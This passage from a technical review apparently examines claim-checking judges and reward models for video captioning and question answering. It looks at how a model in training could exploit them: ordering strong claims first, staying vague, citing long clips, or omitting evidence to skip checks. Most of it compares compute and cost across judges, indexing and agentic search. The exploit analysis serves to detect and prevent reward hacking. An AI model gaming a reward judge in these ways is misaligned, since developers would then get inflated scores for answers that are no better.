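| Putting weak claims last | Three well-supported claims, followed by guesses | None in *SER*, which scores only the first three |
| Citing nothing | "Lemon", with no times or objects | The format reward in *SER*, which gives full credit only if the answer includes a readable claim |

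CuRe has its own safeguard against vagueness. Its matching instructions assign low confidence to a claim that omits a key detail such as colour or number, so "the cook adds an ingredient" should fail to match the lemon claim and earn at most half credit. Saying "lime" earns zero, so a captioner that can't tell which fruit it is scores better by being vague. This is reasonable when the captioner is uncertain, but unhelpful if it gives vague answers routinely.

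If a clip only has to contain the event somewhere, a model may cite long stretches of video. In Huang and colleagues' data, the average piece of evidence lasts 34 seconds and the average video 178 seconds. Citing a whole video of average length would give an overlap of about 19%, which limits the match to about 0.19 even with a perfect description. Their F1 score also discourages both padded lists and very short ones. However, this method requires someone to annotate the evidence for every question.

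*SER* scores only the first three claims in an answer to save computation. Suppose an answer makes five claims, three that would score 0.9 and two that would score 0.1. The average over all five is 0.58, but the answer earns 0.9 if the three stronger claims come first. Scoring three claims at random would take the same computation and give 0.58 on average, whatever the order. A model could still earn a high reward by making a single strong claim, because *SER* averages the scores without the correction for short lists that Pu and colleagues use.

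A model might also avoid Argos's evidence checks by citing no evidence, since Argos runs them only when an answer contains points or time segments. If the reward formula leaves out a missing evidence score, a correct answer with no evidence would get a higher reward than one with imperfect evidence. Counting the missing score as zero would remove that incentive.

A judge that agrees well with people before training can still be open to any of these exploits. The referee in *SER* had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings on 750 examples, but training favours the answers that the referee overrates, and these may be rare in such a sample. Developers can check for exploits by having people, or a verifier not used in the reward, score new answers at intervals during training. If the reward keeps rising while the independent scores stay flat or fall, the model is probably exploiting the judge.

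## What claim checking costs in computation

Training with a reward model can mean scoring tens of thousands of answers, so the cost of each verdict matters. Most of that cost is usually the video that the models take in. For a single-pass judge, the number of video tokens is:

single pass = F × t

F is the number of frames and t is the number of tokens per frame. For a claim-checking judge, the total is:

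claim checking = D + (n × k × L × t) + I / A

D is the computation needed to split the answer, n is the number of claims, k is the number of clips per claim, and L is the number of frames per clip. I is the computation needed to build an index, which the judge does only once per video, and A is the number of answers that share the index. D is small because splitting involves only text, and a 240-word answer takes 300 to 400 tokens.

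### One hour of video, and two minutes

Suppose the judge takes one frame per second at 100 tokens per frame, including sound, which is the low-resolution rate in Google's *Video understanding*. Suppose also that the answer makes 12 claims and the judge retrieves three 30-second clips for each. The table leaves out the computation for splitting the answer into claims and indexing the footage.

| Method | Tokens for one hour | Tokens for two minutes |
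|---|---|---|
| Single pass at one frame per second | 360,000 | 12,000 |
| Single pass with at most 128 frames | 12,800 | 12,000 |
| Three clips for each of 12 claims | 108,000 | 108,000 |
| Whole video again for each of 12 claims | 4,320,000 | 144,000 |

For the hour-long video, claim checking takes 30% as much computation as watching the whole video, but about eight times as much as the usual pass over a sample of it. For the two-minute video, claim checking takes nine times as much computation as a single pass, and showing the whole video again for each claim takes 12 times as much.

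The computation needed to check retrieved clips depends on the number of claims, not the length of the video. Twelve claims need 18 minutes of footage in total, so a single pass at one frame per second takes less computation for any video shorter than that. For an hour-long video, the single pass starts to take less computation at 40 claims.

With a short video, the judge can avoid most of the extra computation by listing all 12 claims in one request. It then processes the video once, using about 12,000 tokens plus the text, and still gives a verdict on each claim. However, it may check each claim less thoroughly when given all 12 at once.

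Taking fewer frames from each clip also reduces computation. With two frames per clip, the 12 claims need only 72 frames, or 7,200 tokens, which is less than the sampled pass. But the frames are then 15 seconds apart, so even in the right clip there is only a 27% chance of catching the four-second squeeze of lemon. One frame every four seconds is enough to catch it but uses 27,000 tokens, about twice as many as the sampled pass. Much of the computation in claim checking therefore comes from looking closely at each clip.

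Written output also adds to the cost, and providers charge more per token for it than for input. According to PPC Land, Gemini 3.6 Flash launched in July 2026 at $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the video input for the hour-long example costs 2 cents for the sampled pass, 16 cents for claim checking and 54 cents for the full pass. If the model writes about 1,450 tokens of reasoning for each verdict, 12 verdicts add 13 cents and a single verdict adds 1 cent. Claim checking then costs about 29 cents, nearly ten times the 3 cents for the sampled pass.

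### Building and searching the index

The computation needed to build an index depends on what the index stores. Deep Video Discovery captions an hour of video from 7,200 frames. At 100 tokens per frame, that is 720,000 tokens, twice as many as a full pass over the video. If only one answer needs checking, showing the judge the whole video would take fewer tokens. With three answers, the index and the claim checks together take slightly fewer tokens than three full passes. With eight answers, as in many training setups, the index adds 90,000 tokens per answer.

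An embedding index needs no captions. Islam and Song use a model with eight billion parameters to compute one embedding for each 30-second clip from its transcript and at most 16 frames, or at most 1,920 frames per hour of video. Their index holds about 100,000 clips in 1.59 gigabytes, so an hour of video takes about two megabytes. A search takes 13 milliseconds on an Nvidia H200 processor, and 12 searches take less than a fifth of a second. Once the index exists, searching it takes almost no computation compared with having a model examine the results.

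They also measured how much they could shrink the index before searches returned less of the right footage. The main measure was how often the top ten results included both segments that a question needs.

- Using four frames per clip instead of 16 lowered this rate from 37.9% to 35.6%. Eight frames gave 38.8%, so the differences may be chance.
- A smaller embedding model, with two billion parameters, halved the storage and nearly halved the search time, but the rate fell to 32.7%.
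- With another embedding model, keeping only the first 1,024 of 4,096 numbers in each embedding cut storage by three quarters and lowered the rate by 0.9 points. Keeping only 64 lowered it by 14.3 points.

Storage is already cheap, so taking fewer frames per clip is probably the most useful of these savings, because it reduces the computation needed to build the index.

### Measured costs in PlaylistEval

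PlaylistEval reports the actual cost of single-pass judging with 128 retrieved frames per pair of answers. The table gives this cost for the seven judges that Islam and Song ran through commercial services. The token counts include input and output.

| Judge | Tokens per pair | Cost per pair | Cost of all 630 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 107,000 | 13.0¢ | $82.21 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 73,000 | 10.9¢ | $68.60 |
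| Qwen-3.8-Max | 51,000 | 5.4¢ | $33.92 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 37,000 | 4.1¢ | $25.79 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 86,000 | 3.4¢ | $21.44 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 86,000 | 1.4¢ | $9.11 |
| Qwen-3.7-Flash | 55,000 | 0.7¢ | $4.32 |

Price was a poor guide to accuracy, since Gemini-3.7-Flash was the most accurate judge and cost about a quarter as much as Gemini-3.1-Pro. Choosing a different model can change the cost more than choosing between claim checking and a sampled pass. The most expensive judge here cost 19 times as much as the cheapest.

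Human judgement costs far more, at about $4.70 per pair for three ratings, even with the relevant clips picked out in advance.

The token counts are well above the 12,800 in the worked example, mainly because of sound. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite processed about 84,000 input tokens per pair. Playing the sound at double speed removed 24,000 of them, which implies that sound at normal speed took about 48,000. Sound takes more tokens than the pictures because the judge receives all 30 seconds of it from each clip but only two frames. The other 36,000 tokens cover the frames and the text, or up to 280 tokens per frame. A claim-checking judge would also need tokens for sound, but could use fewer by working from transcripts or by leaving out the sound for purely visual claims.

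Islam and Song changed several settings of the same judge to find out what extra spending buys.

| Setting | Input tokens per pair | Cost of all 630 pairs | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (medium reasoning, low resolution) | 84,000 | $9.11 | – |
| Minimal reasoning | 84,000 | $8.26 | −7.8 points |
| Low reasoning | 84,000 | $8.79 | −0.3 points |
| High reasoning | 84,000 | $9.50 | +0.2 points |
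| High-resolution frames | 186,000 | $18.83 | +1.3 points |
| Sound at double speed | 60,000 | $6.84 | +1.6 points |

Raising reasoning from minimal to low was by far the best value for money, adding 7.5 points for 53 cents. High-resolution frames doubled the cost for a gain that could be due to chance. Speeding up the audio cut the cost by a quarter with no sign of harm. These results come from one fairly weak judge, and high-resolution frames might help more when a verifier has to read a thermometer or tell a lime from a lemon.

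### The cost of rewards during training

Gao and colleagues describe their claim-level caption reward, CuRe, as compute-intensive. Training took about 62.5 hours on 32 Nvidia H20 processors, or about 2,000 processor-hours. The large model behind the reward had to split, check and match 64,000 captions during training, which required at least 192,000 calls. Gao and colleagues don't break down the processor-hours, so it is unclear how many were spent on the reward.

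The amount of computation required also affected the quality of the evidence. Gao and colleagues chose settings such as the weight given to precision from preliminary experiments, because a systematic search would have needed too many calls to the large model. They also cite computation as a reason for testing few verifiers and not repeating their training runs.

A reward like CuRe would cost more if its verifier had to search long videos. Scoring 64,000 answers about hour-long videos would take 6.9 billion video tokens with the 12-claim method and 0.8 billion with the sampled pass. At Gemini 3.6 Flash's launch price, the 12-claim method would cost about $10,400 and the sampled pass about $1,200, excluding indexing and written output.

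### Agents that decide where to look

An agent can use a fixed number of frames on the footage it rates as most useful. *NexSight* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps with 310 questions about videos averaging 41 minutes. The questions cover things like counts, the order of events, or the exact moment something changes. The test covers answering questions, not judging answers.

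The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, always received 128 frames: 32 spread over the whole video, then 16 from each of six 30-second windows. It answered 112 questions correctly when the windows were evenly spaced and 127 when it chose them itself. The gain of 4.8 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −1.0 to 10.5, so it could be due to chance.

Choosing the windows raised the share of annotated evidence that appeared in the frames from 20% to 41%. Accuracy rose from 6% to 36% when the model had to find the moment of a change, but it didn't improve for counting or for putting events in order. The same model also answered 135 questions correctly when given 128 evenly spaced frames in a single input, so with so few frames, having the agent choose where to look was no better than sampling evenly.

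Without the 128-frame limit, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 169 questions correctly and used an average of 211 frames and 253,000 tokens per question. The models that Xie and colleagues tested this way averaged between 225,000 and 506,000 tokens per question. More searching didn't always help. Qwen3.5-397B used over 400,000 tokens per question but did slightly worse than with 128 evenly spaced frames. Training raised a smaller model's correct answers from 66 to 131 with about the same number of tokens.

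These totals are far higher than you would expect from the number of frames. Sharper frames and written reasoning may explain part of the difference, but agents also tend to reread their whole history each time they call the model. Suppose an agent checks the 12 claims in one conversation, and each claim adds 9,000 tokens of footage. It reads 9,000 tokens for the first claim, 18,000 for the second, and so on up to 108,000 for the last, or 702,000 across all 12. Checking each claim in a separate conversation takes 108,000 in total. Separate checks can also run at the same time, while an agent has to wait for each result before it chooses the next step.

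Some studies count tool calls instead of tokens, as Yu and colleagues do for agents that read captions of clips. This is a fair measure when every agent has the same tools, but it is a poor guide to how much computation a video judge uses, because one call might return a sentence and another 50 frames.

### Google's figures for its agentic mode

Doshi and Lučić of Google DeepMind claim that Gemini's agentic video mode cuts token use by up to 88% and cost by up to 66%, and improves accuracy by up to 7%. These are the company's own figures, and they also are for answering questions. PPC Land took the following results for Gemini 3.7 Flash from Google's charts.

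| Test | Tokens per question, standard | Tokens per question, agentic | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1H-VideoQA | 397,600 | 47,700 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| LVBench | 300,300 | 36,000 | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Minerva | 80,900 | 33,600 | 73.7% | 79.0% |

The largest savings and the largest accuracy gain come from different tests. The 7% accuracy gain is a relative increase, since the score on Minerva rose 5.3 percentage points, from 73.7% to 79.0%. PPC Land suggests that cost fell less than token use because the agent writes more reasoning, which Google bills at the higher output rate.

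The standard mode in these tests takes one frame per second from the whole video, so the savings are relative to a full pass. On 1H-VideoQA, the agentic mode still uses 47,700 tokens, almost four times the 12,800 in the example of a sampled pass. At that rate, a judge that made a separate agentic request for each of 12 claims would use 572,400 tokens, more than the standard mode uses for the whole video. The judge would do better to put all the claims in one request.

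The agentic mode can also be slower. Google recommends the standard mode for clips under five minutes when speed matters, because the agent has to reason and load footage before it starts to answer.

### Ways to spend less

When a judge scores several answers about one video, the simplest saving is to reuse the index. Caching can also save computation by storing the model's processed version of the video. According to Google's *Context caching*, cached tokens cost less in later requests, but Google charges for storage time. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash cost $0.30 per million input tokens, or $0.03 per million for cached tokens. Showing an hour of video for each of 12 claims would then cost $1.30 without caching. With caching, it would cost 11 cents to process the video once and 13 cents to use it 12 times, plus storage. Showing three retrieved clips per claim would cost only 3 cents,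 so caching is most useful for claims that need the whole video, such as counts. These figures are estimates from published prices, not measurements of a judge.

A judge that compares two answers can save computation by checking only the claims on which they differ. Suppose two answers make 12 claims each and share 11 of them, and each check takes 9,000 tokens. Checking each answer's claims separately takes 24 checks, or 216,000 tokens. Checking the shared claims only once reduces this to 13 checks, or 117,000 tokens. Checking only the two claims that differ takes 18,000 tokens, not much more than a sampled pass. VideoHV-Agent works in a similar way, but its tests measured accuracy, not the computation saved.

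If one contradicted claim is enough to reject an answer, the judge can stop as soon as it finds one. With one false claim in a random position among 12, a perfect judge would need 6.5 checks on average instead of 12. If it caught the false claim only 54% of the time, as in the earlier error model, it would need about nine. A fully true answer would still need all 12. The judge also can't stop early when the score is based on the share of supported claims, because it has to check every claim to calculate that share.

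A judge can run the checks that need little computation first, so that fewer answers reach the ones that need more. Islam and Song built PlaylistEval's questions this way, applying rules and text-only checks before any model verified the questions against the video. Each accepted question still cost 94 cents, including failed attempts, and the two models that process video accounted for over 90% of that. Islam and Song didn't measure what the questions would have cost without the early checks. A judge could similarly reject self-contradictory answers before looking at any footage.

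A judge can also begin with a single pass and send only uncertain cases to the full claim check. One sign of uncertainty is a verdict that changes when the two answers swap places. Gemini-3.7-Flash changed its verdict on 21.6% of PlaylistEval pairs. Running two sampled passes on every pair, then 24 claim checks on each pair whose verdict changed, would use about 72,000 tokens per pair on average, a third of the tokens needed to check every pair in full.

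Running the claim check only when a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers saves computation, but it misses pairs the judge gets wrong in both orders. Gemini-3.7-Flash chose the worse answer in both orders for 13.2% of pairs, so accuracy couldn't rise above 86.8% even if the claim check never made a mistake. A weaker first judge would save less computation. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite changed its verdict on 47.5% of pairs, so almost half would need the full check, and another 15.2% would be wrong but never checked. Islam and Song measured how often the verdicts changed, but the savings and the accuracy limit are estimates because they didn't add a claim check.
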